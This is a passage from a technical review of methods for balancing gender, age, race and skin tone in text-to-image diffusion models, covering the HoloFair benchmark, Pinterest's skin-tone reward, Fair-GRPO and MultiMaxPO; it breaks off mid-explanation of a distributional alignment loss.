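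Race shows a similar difference. A balanced generator would include all five of the paper's race categories in 86 percent of 16-picture sets, while Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium did so for 9 percent of occupations. The paper's training method raised the model's pooled Fairness Score from 0.494 to 0.771, but the share of occupations with all five groups rose only to 19 percent. This suggests that much of the improvement came from different occupations leaning toward different groups. For someone who asks for pictures of one occupation, the balance within that prompt matters more than the pooled score. For "underwriter", the original model drew 11 White people, 4 Latino people, 1 Indian person and no Black or East Asian people, for a Fairness Score of 0.33.

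Counting which groups appear does not measure how balanced a set is. A set split 12/1/1/1/1 includes all five groups but has a Fairness Score of only 0.31.

### Single attributes and combinations

A set of pictures can be balanced on each attribute separately but skewed in how the attributes combine. Suppose that 8 of 16 pictures show young women and the other 8 show old men. Gender and age are both balanced, but young men and old women never appear. The counts for the four combinations are 8, 8, 0 and 0, which gives a Fairness Score of 0.33. When Shen and colleagues trained a model to produce 75 percent young and 25 percent old people, they set the age target separately within each combination of gender and race so that the model wouldn't draw only young White women and old Black men.

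Their results also show that improving one attribute does little for the others. These are the average pairwise gaps for occupations that they did not use in training:

| Attribute balanced in training | Gender gap | Race gap | Gap over eight combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.67 | 0.42 | 0.21 |
| Gender | 0.23 | 0.44 | 0.20 |
| Race | 0.74 | 0.12 | 0.14 |
| Both, in combination | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.06 |

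Training for gender alone left the combinations of gender and race almost as skewed as before, and training for race alone made the gender gap slightly larger. Only training on the combinations reduced all three gaps substantially.

Fu and colleagues treat each combination of gender and race as a separate group, so two genders and three races make six groups. This test is stricter than checking each attribute separately, because equal shares across the combinations also balance each attribute. It also needs many more pictures. With two genders and five races, even a perfectly balanced generator would include all ten groups in only 7 percent of 16-picture sets.

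### Neutral prompts and loaded ones

Small changes in the wording of the prompt can also change the score. Onoda and colleagues tested the original Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on the same 200 occupations with several sentence patterns. Using the same classifier, the model's pooled Fairness Score for race was 0.56 for "a candid photo of a [occupation] at work" and 0.33 for "a professional headshot of a [occupation]".

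*HoloFair*, a benchmark by Chen and colleagues, tests this kind of sensitivity. It uses 300 neutral prompts for pictures of "a person" and 450 that add loaded descriptions based on nine words: aggressive, compassionate, gentle, intelligent, poor, professional, successful, trustworthy and unprofessional. Chen and colleagues chose the words using the Stereotype Content Model, the social psychology theory that people judge others mainly by competence and warmth. None of the words specifies a gender, age or race, so the benchmark's target balance is the same with or without them. The prompts also vary in framing, style, lighting, background and facial expression, and each model generates 20 pictures per prompt.

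The benchmark first computes normalized entropy h for gender, age and race, and combines the three into a geometric mean:

g = (h_gender · h_age · h_race)^(1/3).

A geometric mean falls to zero if any of its parts is zero, so good gender balance can't make up for showing only one race. The benchmark then reports three scores:

- Intrinsic diversity (ID) is the value of g for the neutral prompts.
- Context-robust conditional diversity (CA) is the 10th percentile of g over the nine loaded words, so it reflects a model's worst cases.
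- The multi-attribute, group-wise bias index (MGBI) combines the two as √(ID · CA).

All three run from 0 to 1, and higher is more balanced. Chen and colleagues audited eight models:

| Model | ID (neutral) | CA (loaded) | MGBI |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1-dev | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| Show-o | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| Bagel | 0.62 | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| SANA-1.5 | 0.78 | 0.38 | 0.55 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 0.75 | 0.37 | 0.53 |
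| Harmon | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.50 |
| SDXL | 0.82 | 0.29 | 0.48 |
| Blip3-o | 0.40 | 0.19 | 0.27 |

SDXL, an earlier member of the Stable Diffusion family, has the best score for neutral prompts and the second worst for loaded ones. Its gender balance is almost perfect for "a person", with an entropy of 0.997. For "successful", the entropy drops to 0.469, equivalent to a nine-to-one split, and the scores for age and race fall to about 0.19 and 0.20.

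FLUX.1-dev has the highest overall score because its mix of people changes little from one description to another, but that mix is only moderately balanced. Its gender score for neutral prompts is 0.81, which corresponds to a gender ratio of about three to one, and its race score is 0.64, well below SDXL's 0.84.

Four of the models, Show-o, Bagel, Harmon and Blip3-o, can interpret images as well as generate them. Chen and colleagues note that these have lower ID scores, averaging about 0.56, compared with 0.76 for the four that only generate images. Under loaded prompts, however, the two groups have nearly the same average CA, at 0.44 and 0.43 respectively.

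Every model scores poorly on age. Even with neutral prompts, all eight age scores lie between 0.55 and 0.66. A model that split its pictures evenly between two of the three age groups and never showed the third would score 0.63.

The differences at the top and bottom of the CA ranking are more reliable than those in between. Because there are only nine words, the 10th percentile depends entirely on a model's two worst. For SDXL these are "successful" and "aggressive", and choosing different words could have changed its rank. The 95 percent confidence interval for SDXL's CA is 0.26 to 0.36. This overlaps with SANA-1.5's interval of 0.30 to 0.54 but is far below FLUX.1-dev's, 0.66 to 0.68. Chen and colleagues also checked whether the ranking depends on the choice of percentile, but for four of the eight models the 5th percentile they print is higher than the 10th, which cannot happen with the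 same data. *HoloFair* also measures gender, age and race separately, so a model that drew successful people only as old men or young women could still score well on both gender and age.

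## Did a fairness reward work in a large-scale test?

In January 2024, Zhang and colleagues at Pinterest and MIT published an early large-scale test of a fairness reward. They trained Stable Diffusion 2 to produce a more even mix of skin tones, and the skew shrank by roughly a fifth on portraits of people at work. Their training prompts were drawn from 240 million captions. Later tests used newer models but were smaller. Chen and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on 10,000 prompts, and Onoda and colleagues trained both that model and FLUX.1-dev on 1,080.

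The Pinterest team tested three rewards, separately and together. One was a fairness reward, which covered skin tone but not gender, age or any other demographic attribute. When Zhang and colleagues published the paper at the computer vision conference ECCV later that year, they replaced "fairness" with "social diversity" in the abstract.

### Captions, pictures and rewards

The team collected 240 million pictures of people from Pinterest and captioned each one with BLIP, a program that describes images in words. It used only the captions as training prompts. The team removed captions that contained terms for race or ethnicity, such as "African", "Asian" or "Indian", so that the prompts would not specify skin tone. This filter catches only explicit terms, so a caption that mentions a sari or a kimono would pass and still suggest a particular group.

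Each round of training used 128 captions. The model generated 16 pictures for each caption, or 2,048 in total, and a classifier sorted them into four skin-tone categories from dark to light. All 16 pictures for a caption received the same reward, which was the negative of the set's parity distance.

The program then picked 5 of the 50 denoising steps at random and updated the network once for each. To limit drift, the team ended each round with a step of ordinary training on a subset of LAION-5B containing 12 million image-text pairs, selected with a program that scores visual appeal. When they left this step out, the pictures became grainy and less realistic.

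All the experiments ran on 128 A100s, which are powerful data-center GPUs. Training with a reward for human preference instead of skin tone converged in about 1,000 rounds and took 12.1 hours. A skin-tone run of the same length would use 128,000 of the 240 million captions, about 0.05 percent, and generate about two million pictures. It would hardly ever repeat a prompt, so the large caption collection mainly provided variety.

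### How much the skew shrank

The team tested the model on two sets of prompts that differ in style from the training captions. One asks for portraits of people in 100 occupations, from accountant and surgeon to juggler and garbage collector. The other consists of 200 descriptions of people with random objects from HRS-Bench, a collection of test prompts for image generators. These are the parity distances, where 0 is perfect balance:

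| Model | 100 occupations | 200 HRS-Bench prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 0.575 | 0.578 |
| Stable Diffusion 2, before training | 0.556 | 0.576 |
| Stable Diffusion 2 with reward-weighted training | 0.562 | 0.527 |
| Stable Diffusion 2 with RAFT | 0.464 | 0.527 |
| Stable Diffusion 2 with Pinterest's method | 0.453 | 0.498 |

The distance fell by 19 percent on occupations and 14 percent on HRS-Bench. In a set of 16 portraits, the drop on occupations is roughly equivalent to going from a 12/2/1/1 split to 10/3/2/1, which still leaves the largest group with six more portraits than it would have in a balanced set. On HRS-Bench, the split goes from about 12/2/1/1 to 11/2/2/1.

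If the tests used 16 pictures per prompt, as training did, even a perfectly balanced generator would average about 0.20 because of chance. Training would then have closed a little under a third of the gap between the original model's score on occupations and the best achievable score.

Zhang and colleagues write on their project page that the fine-tuned model "greatly reduces" the original model's skin-tone bias, especially for occupations with strong stereotypes. In their examples, dentists and judges, the original model generated mostly light-skinned people, while the fine-tuned model generated a much more even mix. The averages suggest that many other occupations changed less. The paper gives no scores for individual occupations, so it is unclear how widely the improvement varied.

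The improvement carried over to prompts that were not among the training captions, so it did not come only from memorizing how to balance particular captions. The results are weaker evidence about other settings, because the team generated the pictures at a guidance scale of 7.0 and a different scale can change a model's skew. The paper also mentions no second skin-tone classifier for the tests, so part of the gain could come from the model adapting to one classifier's errors.

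### A simpler method came close

The two other training methods in the table also use a reward, but with ordinary denoising training. RAFT (reward-ranked fine-tuning) generates pictures with the current model, keeps those with the highest rewards (one in 24 in this comparison) and trains the model on them. Reward-weighted training used only pictures from the original model. The skin-tone comparison leaves out two methods that need a differentiable reward.

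On occupations, RAFT scores 0.464, almost as good as the 0.453 of Pinterest's method. The paper gives no margins of error, but they can be estimated roughly. For a set of 16 with a skew of this size, the parity distance varies by chance with a standard deviation of about 0.13. With one set for each of 100 occupations, the difference between two models would have a standard error of about 0.02. RAFT's deficit of 0.011 is well within that margin, while the improvement of 0.103 over the original model is about five standard errors. On HRS-Bench, which has twice as many prompts, Pinterest's method leads RAFT by 0.029, a little more than two standard errors.

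So there is good evidence that training on the reward reduced the skew, but only weak evidence that the policy gradient reduced it more than RAFT did. The two methods differed more clearly in image quality. According to Zhang and colleagues, RAFT tended to overfit and produced oversaturated, less realistic images, for example in its portraits of police officers. They attribute this to RAFT learning only from the latest model's best pictures, which makes it depend on how varied those pictures still are. In their human-preference experiment, RAFT's training broke down altogether.

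Reward-weighted training had no measurable benefit on occupations. One likely reason is that it can only reweight pictures from the original model, which very rarely produces balanced sets. If a model generates the four groups in proportions of 12/2/1/1, only about one in 900,000 of its 16-picture sets will have four pictures of each group. Pinterest's method has the same difficulty at the start of training, when it must learn from small differences between skewed sets. But it generates new pictures with the current model in every round, so each improvement makes the next round's sets a little more balanced.

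### What human raters compared

Pinterest also hired people to judge skin-tone diversity, as a check that does not depend on a classifier. For each prompt, raters saw two sets of six pictures, generated by different models from the same starting noise, and chose the set with better skin-tone diversity. Zhang and colleagues told raters that "a portrait of a police officer" should produce a balanced mix of light and dark skin. They illustrated this with portraits of a chemist and a builder, where one set contains mostly light-skinned people and the other is mixed.

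The paper shows the votes in a chart and gives no percentages in its text. According to its abstract, people preferred the team's pictures to those from the original model 80.3 percent of the time, but that figure measures general appeal and match to the prompt, not the mix of skin tones.

Six pictures are also too few to show a change of this size reliably. If training reduced the largest group's share from 12 in 16 to 10 in 16 for every prompt, and the two sets were independent, the fine-tuned model's set would contain fewer people from the largest group in 57 percent of comparisons, the same number in 22 percent and more in 21 percent. So even perfectly accurate raters would often see no difference or prefer the original model. Because raters only compared two sets, their votes could show which model was more diverse but not whether either was close to balanced.

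### Use in Pinterest's products

Pinterest does not appear to have used the skin-tone reward in a product. The company's most detailed recent account of its image generation, *Pinterest Canvas* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), describes neither a fairness reward nor any reinforcement learning. Two members of the 2024 team, Eric Tzeng and Dmitry Kislyuk, co-wrote the paper. Canvas is a family of models that Pinterest trained from scratch, starting with more than 2.6 billion text-image pairs.

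Pinterest's Canvas tools for advertisers also largely avoid the problem. One adds a background to a product photo and the other extends a picture at the top and bottom, and both reject input pictures that contain people. Canvas does use a reward model, which Wang and colleagues trained on human reviewers' past decisions. Canvas uses it to predict defects and select the best of several finished pictures, but not to train the generator.

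### Why a shared reward is noisy

Giving all 16 pictures in a set the same reward makes learning inefficient, because the reward does not distinguish pictures that improve the balance from pictures that worsen it. Suppose the model generates two sets of dentists, both with light-skinned people as the largest group. The first splits 10/3/2/1 and gets a reward of −0.44, and the second splits 13/1/1/1 and gets −0.65. If training compares only these two sets, every picture in the first gets an advantage of 1 and every picture in the second gets −1. The update then makes ten portraits of light-skinned dentists more likely and three portraits of darker-skinned dentists less likely, although the model already draws too many light-skinned dentists and too few darker-skinned ones.

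These errors cancel out when both sets are counted. The light-skinned portraits receive ten positive advantages and thirteen negative ones, for a total of −3. The other portraits receive six positive and three negative, for a total of +3. The update as a whole therefore moves toward balance, but only slightly, because most of the 32 advantages cancel out.

An argument that Onoda and colleagues use for their own set-level score explains why the direction is right on average. Let R(S) be the reward of a set S, and let S₋ᵢ be the same set without picture i. Then

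R(S) = R(S₋ᵢ) + [R(S) − R(S₋ᵢ)].

The first term depends only on the other pictures, and the second is the difference that picture i makes. In a policy gradient, both terms multiply ∇ log p for picture i, the direction that makes this picture more likely. That direction averages to zero over all the pictures the model could have drawn, because their probabilities must add up to 1 and some can rise only if others fall. The average is still zero after multiplying by the first term, which does not depend on picture i. The first term therefore adds only noise, and the second contains everything the model can learn from that picture. This is exact for the basic policy gradient but only approximate once training adds clipping and normalization.

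A picture's advantage depends mostly on which other 15 pictures happen to be in its set. In a set split 12/2/1/1, the parity distance is 0.58. Removing one of the twelve pictures in the largest group would lower it to 0.56, and removing the only picture in one of the smallest groups would raise it to 0.64, so a single picture changes the reward by 0.02 to 0.06. But chance alone makes the rewards of sets drawn from the same mix vary with a standard deviation of about 0.12.

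Differences between prompts add more noise, because Pinterest's method compares each set's reward with the average over all 128 captions in the batch. If the model already draws a fairly even mix for a caption, nearly all the pictures for it receive positive advantages, including those from the largest group. Nearly all the pictures for a caption with a very uneven mix receive negative advantages, including the few from rare groups. This noise also averages out, but only over many rounds.

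GRPO would not solve the problem, because it compares pictures only within their own set. All 16 pictures have the same reward, so each reward would equal the average and every advantage would be zero. The model can learn from a shared reward only if training compares different sets. The sets can come from different prompts, as at Pinterest, or from the same prompt, which takes more computation.

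Larger batches reduce the noise slowly, since halving it takes four times as many sets. The paper does not test how much of the remaining skew comes from this noise. The continued training on LAION pictures may also have limited the model's improvement, and the experiment does not separate the two effects because every skin-tone result in the table comes from a shared reward.

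## Which images in a batch should be rewarded?

If all the pictures in a set share one reward, training does not favor those that improve the set's balance over those that worsen it. Two methods from 2026 give each picture its own reward, which depends on the other pictures generated for the same prompt. Fair-GRPO, from the *HoloFair* paper by Chen and colleagues, counts the pictures in each group and favors those from groups with few pictures. MultiMaxPO, by Onoda and colleagues, favors the best example of each group. Both build on GRPO, which works here because the pictures in a set no longer all get the same reward.

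### From a balance score to a reward for each picture

Passaro, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Distribution-Based Regularization for Reward Fine-Tuning Diffusion and Flow Models*, give a general recipe for turning a score of the model's whole output into a reward for one picture. Let F be a measure of balance and pₖ the share of group k. A small update to the network changes each share a little, and F changes by the slope of F for that share times the change in the share. A share is itself an average, of 1 for every picture in the group and 0 for every other picture, so a policy gradient can raise or lower it like any average reward. Together these facts give

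∇F = average of [ sₖ · ∇ log p(x) ], with sₖ = ∂F/∂pₖ,

where k is the group that picture x belongs to. The right reward for a picture is therefore the slope of the balance score for its group.

For the Pinterest reward, which is the negative parity distance, the recipe gives a slope of −(pₖ − 1/K) / distance. If 16 pictures were split 12/2/1/1 among four groups, each picture in the largest group would get −0.86, each of the two in the next group +0.22, and each single picture +0.32. Zhang and colleagues gave all 16 pictures the same reward, −0.58.

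The recipe makes Fair-GRPO and MultiMaxPO easier to compare, because each corresponds to a different balance score. Passaro and colleagues do not use it for fairness. They add a reward for staying close to the original model's output, which they acknowledge preserves that model's biases along with its variety.

### Fair-GRPO: counting the pictures in each group

For each prompt, Chen and colleagues generate 20 pictures and classify them by gender, age and race. If a picture's group has n of the N pictures in the set, its base reward for that attribute is

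base reward = log[ (N − n) / n ].

This is zero for a group that makes up half the set, positive for a smaller group and negative for a larger one. With more than two groups, however, a balanced set would not score zero. In a set split 4/4/4/4, every picture would get log 3, or 1.10. The method therefore subtracts the average of the base rewards over the groups. For the 12/2/1/1 set that average is 1.57:

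| Pictures in the group | Base reward | Reward after centering |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | −1.10 | −2.66 |
| 2 | +1.95 | +0.38 |
| 1 | +2.71 | +1.14 |
| 1 | +2.71 | +1.14 |

The log-ratio is the slope of a balance score, the sum over all groups of −pₖ log pₖ − (1 − pₖ) log(1 − pₖ). This score is closely related to the entropy that *HoloFair* uses for testing, and it is highest when all groups have equal shares.

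Next, the method clips the reward to between −5 and 5, which matters when a group is missing. A tiny constant ε, added to the numerator and denominator, prevents division by zero but makes the missing group's base reward huge. With an ε of one millionth, a set split 13/2/1/0 gives the missing group a base reward of 16.6. This raises the average so much that the other three groups' rewards fall to −6.4, −3.0 and −2.2, and clipping raises the −6.4 to −5. Every picture then has a negative reward, but the picture from the rarest group present still ranks highest and can get a positive advantage once training subtracts an average. Chen and colleagues use a running average for each prompt.

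The picture's total reward is a weighted sum,

R = w₁ · r(gender) + w₂ · r(age) + w₃ · r(race),

with all three weights set to 1. Adding the parts lets one attribute mask another. Take a set of 20 with 15 women and 5 men, ages split 14/5/1 and races split 12/3/2/2/1. A young man of the largest racial group gets +1.10 for gender, −1.91 for age and −2.14 for race. His total of −2.95 is almost exactly the set's average, so this set gives the model practically no reason to draw more men like him, even though it has too few men. Other men in the set do get credit, and the effect averages out over many sets.

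The sum also leaves out combinations of attributes. If gender and race are each balanced, every picture's reward for both is zero, even when all the White and Asian people are men. Chen and colleagues list this as a limitation and suggest rewarding balance across combinations in future work.

### How much Fair-GRPO improved balance

Chen and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on six RTX 4090s, which are consumer graphics cards. They left the original network unchanged and trained a small set of added weights. The table gives their overall fairness index, MGBI, which combines balance on neutral prompts with near-worst-case balance on loaded ones:

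| Method | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.655 | 0.521 |
| UCE (edits the attention layers) | 0.651 | 0.577 |
| Balancing Act (steers generation) | 0.664 | 0.579 |
| InterpretDiffusion (steers generation) | 0.662 | not tested |
| EFA (changes the attention layers) | 0.708 | not tested |
| Fine-tuning on labeled face pictures | not tested | 0.619 |
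| Fair-GRPO | 0.788 | 0.677 |

The figure for ordinary fine-tuning is probably slightly too high, since the two component scores printed beside it give 0.597. With either figure, Fair-GRPO clearly leads on both models, and the paper's automatic measures show little change in image quality. But one classifier, SpaFreq, supplied both the training reward and the test scores, so some of the lead may come from the model adapting to it.

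On neutral prompts, normalized entropy rose most for race on Stable Diffusion 1.5, from 0.61 to 0.90. Entropy for age rose on both models but stayed low. On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, for example, it rose from 0.50 to 0.62.

The results for loaded prompts are mixed. On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, race entropy rose for all nine test words, but age entropy fell for five and gender entropy fell for three. The rarer gender's share of the pictures rose from about 0.5 to 9 percent for "aggressive" and from 2.5 to 9 percent for "intelligent", but fell from 8 to 5.5 percent for "successful" and from 27 to 21 percent for "professional".

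The index is more favorable because its component for loaded prompts depends only on the two worst words. Before training, these were "aggressive" and "intelligent", and both improved a great deal. The component therefore rose from 0.37 to 0.56, although "successful" got worse and became the new worst word.

Chen and colleagues also trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with each part of the reward alone. The gender reward raised the index to 0.630, the race reward to 0.591 and the age reward to 0.581, compared with 0.677 for all three together. The original model already had almost perfect gender balance on neutral prompts, with an entropy of 0.987, so most of the gain from the gender reward must have come from the loaded prompts or from side effects on age and race.

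### MultiMaxPO: the best example of each group

Onoda and colleagues do not sort pictures into groups during training. A scoring program gives each picture a number from 0 to 1 for every group, such as 0.50 for White, 0.45 for Latino and 0.05 for the rest. The score of a set is

set score = Σ_d maxᵢ r_d(xᵢ),

where r_d(xᵢ) is picture i's score for group d. In words, take the highest score that any picture in the set has for each group, and add up these maxima. The order of the two operations is essential. Each picture's race scores add up to 1, so adding them first would give every picture the same total and leave nothing to compare.

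In the simplest version, an image gets credit for a group only if removing it would lower the batch's highest score for that group, and the credit equals the drop. If the three highest scores for "Black" in a batch are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1, the top image gets 0.3 for that group and the other two get nothing. Different images can get credit for different groups.

To see why this leads to balance, suppose the scoring program is always certain, so that every picture scores 1 for one group and 0 for the others. The set score is then the number of groups that appear. A group with share q is absent from all k pictures with probability (1 − q)^k, so the expected set score is

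expected coverage = Σ_d [ 1 − (1 − q_d)^k ].

With shares of 12/16, 2/16, 1/16 and 1/16, a set of four pictures contains 1.86 groups on average. With equal shares it contains 2.73.

The slope of the coverage with respect to a group's share q is k(1 − q)^(k−1). In this example, it is 3.30 for a group with a share of 1/16 but only 0.06 for the largest group, which nearly every set already contains. Moving probability from the largest group to a rare one therefore raises the coverage. Such moves stop helping only when all the slopes are equal, which for k above 1 requires equal shares. Because each group's slope falls as its share grows, equal shares give the only maximum.

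With k = 1, the formula reduces to the sum of the shares, which is always 1, so changing the mix cannot raise the coverage. In practice, the k = 1 version still learned a little about race because Onoda and colleagues rescale each group's scores separately, which gives rare groups more weight.

### Estimating credit from subsets

If a picture earned credit only when removing it lowered the highest score for a group, most pictures in a large set would earn nothing. Onoda and colleagues therefore generate 16 pictures for each prompt but define the objective for smaller sets of k pictures, where k is the number of groups. For five race categories, they compare each picture with all 1,365 possible choices of four from the other 15. A picture's credit for a group is the average amount by which its score for that group exceeds the best score among the four, counting zero when it does not.

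For the 12/2/1/1 set, k = 4 because there are four groups. If the scoring program assigns pictures to groups with complete certainty, the picture in each group of one earns 1.00 for its own group, because no other picture belongs to that group. Each picture in the group of two earns 0.80, because its partner is absent from 80 percent of the comparisons. Each picture in the largest group earns 0.01.

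Credit is never negative, so training also needs to subtract a baseline from it. *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* (Takashiro, Nishimori and colleagues, 2026) sets each picture's baseline to the average credit of the other pictures, calculated with that picture left out of their comparisons as well. If it were included, a high score would reduce the others' credit and so lower the picture's own baseline. When it is left out, the advantages add up to zero in every set and do not bias the gradient.

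Finally, the method divides the advantages for each group by their standard deviation and adds them up. In the example, each picture in the largest group gets roughly −0.3, each of the pair +0.4 and each single picture +1.5. Fair-GRPO's rewards, normalized within the set, would give −0.6, +1.5 and +2.0. Both methods therefore rank the pictures in the same order when the labels are certain, and they differ mainly on pictures that are hard to classify.

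Unequal shares are also easier to target with Fair-GRPO than with MultiMaxPO. In Fair-GRPO, the designer replaces the log-ratio with log(N · tₖ / n), where tₖ is the desired share, and the reward is zero when the set matches the target. In MultiMaxPO, the designer can give some groups more weight, but the resulting shares also depend on k. If one of nine groups has eight times the weight of each of the others, its best share under the coverage formula is 66 percent for k = 3 but only 16 percent for k = 32.

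### Tests where the groups are known

Onoda and colleagues first tested the method on the toy model with nine categories, without any images. Training with k = 16 raised the rarest category's probability from 0.01 to 0.11, almost exactly one ninth. Its chance of appearing at least once among 16 samples rose from about 15 to 85 percent. The Fairness Score was close to 1 for every k of 4 or more.

In the toy test, the objective behaves as the formula predicts, but a diffusion model is much harder to steer than a list of nine probabilities. The next test was to train Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with scores for seven color categories, such as red, cool and dark gray tones. A fixed rule calculates these scores from the pixels, so there is no classifier to make mistakes or be fooled. Each picture's seven scores add up to 1, so a single picture cannot score high in every category.

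They then generated 12 pictures for each of a set of new prompts, took the highest score for each color and averaged these scores. The original model scored 0.236, the k = 1 version 0.227 and MultiMaxPO 0.370. MultiMaxPO's pictures of a given subject covered the colors much better, and this time the improvement appeared in real images. Colors are an easy case, though, because almost any subject can appear in almost any color.

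### Results for race and gender

For the fairness experiments, Onoda and colleagues scored pictures with CLIP, a model that measures how well a picture matches a text. They compared each picture with descriptions such as "a portrait of an East Asian face" and converted the matches into scores for five race categories. They trained on 1,080 neutral prompts and tested on 200 new occupations. One run on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium took about 19 to 23 H100 GPU-hours.

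The table gives pooled Fairness Scores measured with FairFace, which was not used in training. The count-based reward is a version of Fair-GRPO built for comparison.

| Model and training | Five race groups | Ten race-and-gender groups |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, original | 0.494 | 0.530 |
| Each picture scored alone (k = 1) | 0.521 | 0.557 |
| Count-based reward | 0.561 | 0.592 |
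| MultiMaxPO | 0.771 | 0.746 |
| FLUX.1-dev, original | 0.387 | 0.416 |
| Each picture scored alone (k = 1) | 0.364 | 0.356 |
| Count-based reward | 0.474 | 0.473 |
| MultiMaxPO | 0.581 | 0.523 |

MultiMaxPO has the highest score in all four comparisons. A vision-language model, also unused in training, ranked MultiMaxPO first in all four. The differences between MultiMaxPO and the count-based reward are larger than the variation from resampling the 200 test prompts.

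In one run on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, the share of White people fell from 57 to 27 percent. The share of Indian people rose from 6 to 14 percent, and the share of East and Southeast Asian people rose from 10 to 19 percent. Black people rose from 3 to 8 percent, still less than half of an equal share, while Latino people became the largest group at 31 percent.

The gains are smaller on FLUX.1-dev than on Stable Diffusion. Each FLUX.1-dev update used 32 pictures instead of 256, so the model trained on 720 sets in total instead of 5,760. The race result also varied more between the three training runs, with a standard deviation of 0.076 compared with 0.013.

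MultiMaxPO's lead over the count-based reward nearly disappears within individual prompts, which is surprising because the method rewards coverage across the images from a single prompt. The original Stable Diffusion model showed an average of 3.32 of the five race groups per occupation. The count-based reward raised this to 3.58 and MultiMaxPO to 3.70, while a perfectly balanced generator would reach 4.86. All five groups appeared for 17 percent of occupations with the count-based reward and 19 percent with MultiMaxPO, a difference no larger than the variation between runs.

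MultiMaxPO hardly changed the average number of race and gender combinations, out of ten, that appeared per occupation, which rose from 4.48 to 4.62. The count-based reward reached 4.69, and perfect balance would give 8.15. MultiMaxPO did help the rarest combination, which appeared for 24 percent of occupations, compared with 14 percent for the original model and 17 percent for the count-based reward. For "underwriter", the original model's 16 pictures covered 5 of the 10 combinations and the fine-tuned model's pictures covered all 10, but Onoda and colleagues chose this occupation because it changed a lot.

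Training on gender alone did not improve Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. Its pooled gender balance was already good, with a Fairness Score of 0.823 from FairFace and more than 0.98 from the other two evaluators. MultiMaxPO lowered the FairFace score slightly, to 0.808, and the count-based reward lowered it to 0.600. On FLUX.1-dev, which generated mostly men, both methods improved gender balance only when the training prompts also named occupations.

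The rescaling step may limit what MultiMaxPO can do with only two groups. Suppose a set has 12 men and 4 women, and the scoring program classifies all of them with complete certainty. After rescaling, each woman gets +1.73 for being a woman and −1.73 for not being a man, and each man gets +0.58 and −0.58. The total is zero for every picture, so the model learns nothing from a clearly skewed set. With k = 2, the value used for gender, this happens for every split from 2/14 to 14/2. Unless a gender has just one picture in the set, the model learns about gender only from differences in the certainty of the classifications.

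### Why the count-based reward did worse

Onoda and colleagues suggest two reasons. First, counting assigns each picture entirely to its highest-scoring group, which discards partial evidence. A picture that scores 0.50 for White and 0.45 for Latino counts only as White. Second, counting gives no credit for a group when no picture is assigned to it. If no picture in the set has Latino as its top label, MultiMaxPO can still credit the one that comes closest.

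Using partial scores did not help by itself. Replacing the whole-number counts with sums of the partial scores gave a FairFace score of 0.557, compared with 0.578 for ordinary counting and 0.773 for MultiMaxPO in the same set of single runs. A reward based on the probability that each group appears at least once, calculated from the same partial scores, reached 0.576. MultiMaxPO's advantage therefore more likely comes from picking out the best example of each group.

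Onoda and colleagues tested a modified Fair-GRPO, so their comparison does not show how the original would have performed. They kept its log-ratio, centering and clipping but used their own prompts, sets of 16 instead of 20, and CLIP instead of SpaFreq. They also counted race alone, or combinations of race and gender, whereas Chen and colleagues add separate rewards for three attributes.

The change of classifier could matter most, because the count-based reward depends on the top label being right. A more accurate classifier would probably help this reward more than it would help MultiMaxPO. On photographs from FairFace's validation set, SpaFreq identified race correctly 89 percent of the time, compared with 77 percent for CLIP on a balanced sample from the same set, though the two tests use somewhat different categories.

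Neither paper compares its method with a reward shared by the whole set, so these experiments do not measure how much individual rewards speed up learning.

### Groups that the model never draws

Both methods can only make the model more likely to produce kinds of pictures it already produces. If all 16 pictures show the same group and the classifier is certain, every picture gets the same reward, and normalizing the rewards within the set leaves the model nothing to learn from. Partial scores help only if some pictures look at least a little more like the missing group than others. Onoda and colleagues state that their method can rebalance groups but cannot create one that the original model never generates.

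Very rare groups pose almost the same problem. A group with a one-in-a-thousand chance of appearing in each picture appears in only 1.6 percent of 16-picture sets. That is about 90 of the 5,760 sets used to train Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and about 11 of the 720 used for FLUX.1-dev.

Steering pictures during generation is one way around this. *Debias Anything* (d'Audiffret, Vladimirova and Franceschi, 2026) assigns every picture in a batch to a group according to quotas. For 16 pictures and four equal groups, each group gets four. At each denoising step, a small added network predicts what the finished pictures will look like, and an algorithm finds the assignment that best fits these predictions. The method then steers each picture toward its assigned group, even if none of the 16 would otherwise have ended up there. It uses no reward and leaves the image generator's weights unchanged,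 but its quotas balance only pictures generated together, so they offer little to a user who asks for one picture at a time. *FairFlow* (2026) also intervenes after training, on FLUX.1-dev and Stable Diffusion 3.

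## Does fairness training need reinforcement learning?

Reinforcement learning is one of several ways to balance how often different groups appear in a model's pictures. Researchers have also trained models with the attribute classifier's gradient, with preferences between whole sets of pictures, and with balanced collections of synthetic pictures. Other methods leave the image generator unchanged and intervene each time it draws a picture. Many of these alternatives can produce groups that the original model almost never draws. Policy-gradient training works poorly for such groups because it has almost no pictures of them to reward.

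### Assigning each picture a group

An attribute classifier is a neural network, so software can calculate a gradient that shows how the pixels of a face would have to change for the classifier to label it a woman instead of a man. Shen and colleagues used this gradient to fine-tune Stable Diffusion 1.5, so their method only has to determine which pictures should change.

The model generates a batch of pictures for one prompt, and the classifier estimates the probability of each group for each face. The program then randomly draws as many labels as there are pictures from the target distribution. For gender with equal shares, each draw is a coin flip. The program matches the labels to the pictures in the way that minimizes the total distance between the labels and the classifier's estimates, a calculation known as optimal transport. If the draw contains eight "woman" labels, they go to the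 eight pictures the classifier rates most likely to show a woman.

Averaging over many draws gives each picture a probability of being matched to each group. The likeliest group becomes the picture's target y, and its probability is the confidence c. The distributional alignment loss, which training lowers, is

L_align = (1/N) · Σᵢ [cᵢ ≥ C] · CE(h(xᵢ), yᵢ),

where N is the number of pictures and h(xᵢ) is the classifier's estimate for picture i. CE is the cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to the target. The bracket equals 1 if the confidence reaches a threshold C and 0 if it does not.

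Suppose that a batch contains 12 men and 4 women. The table ranks the pictures from most to least female and gives the targets that follow from the coin flips:

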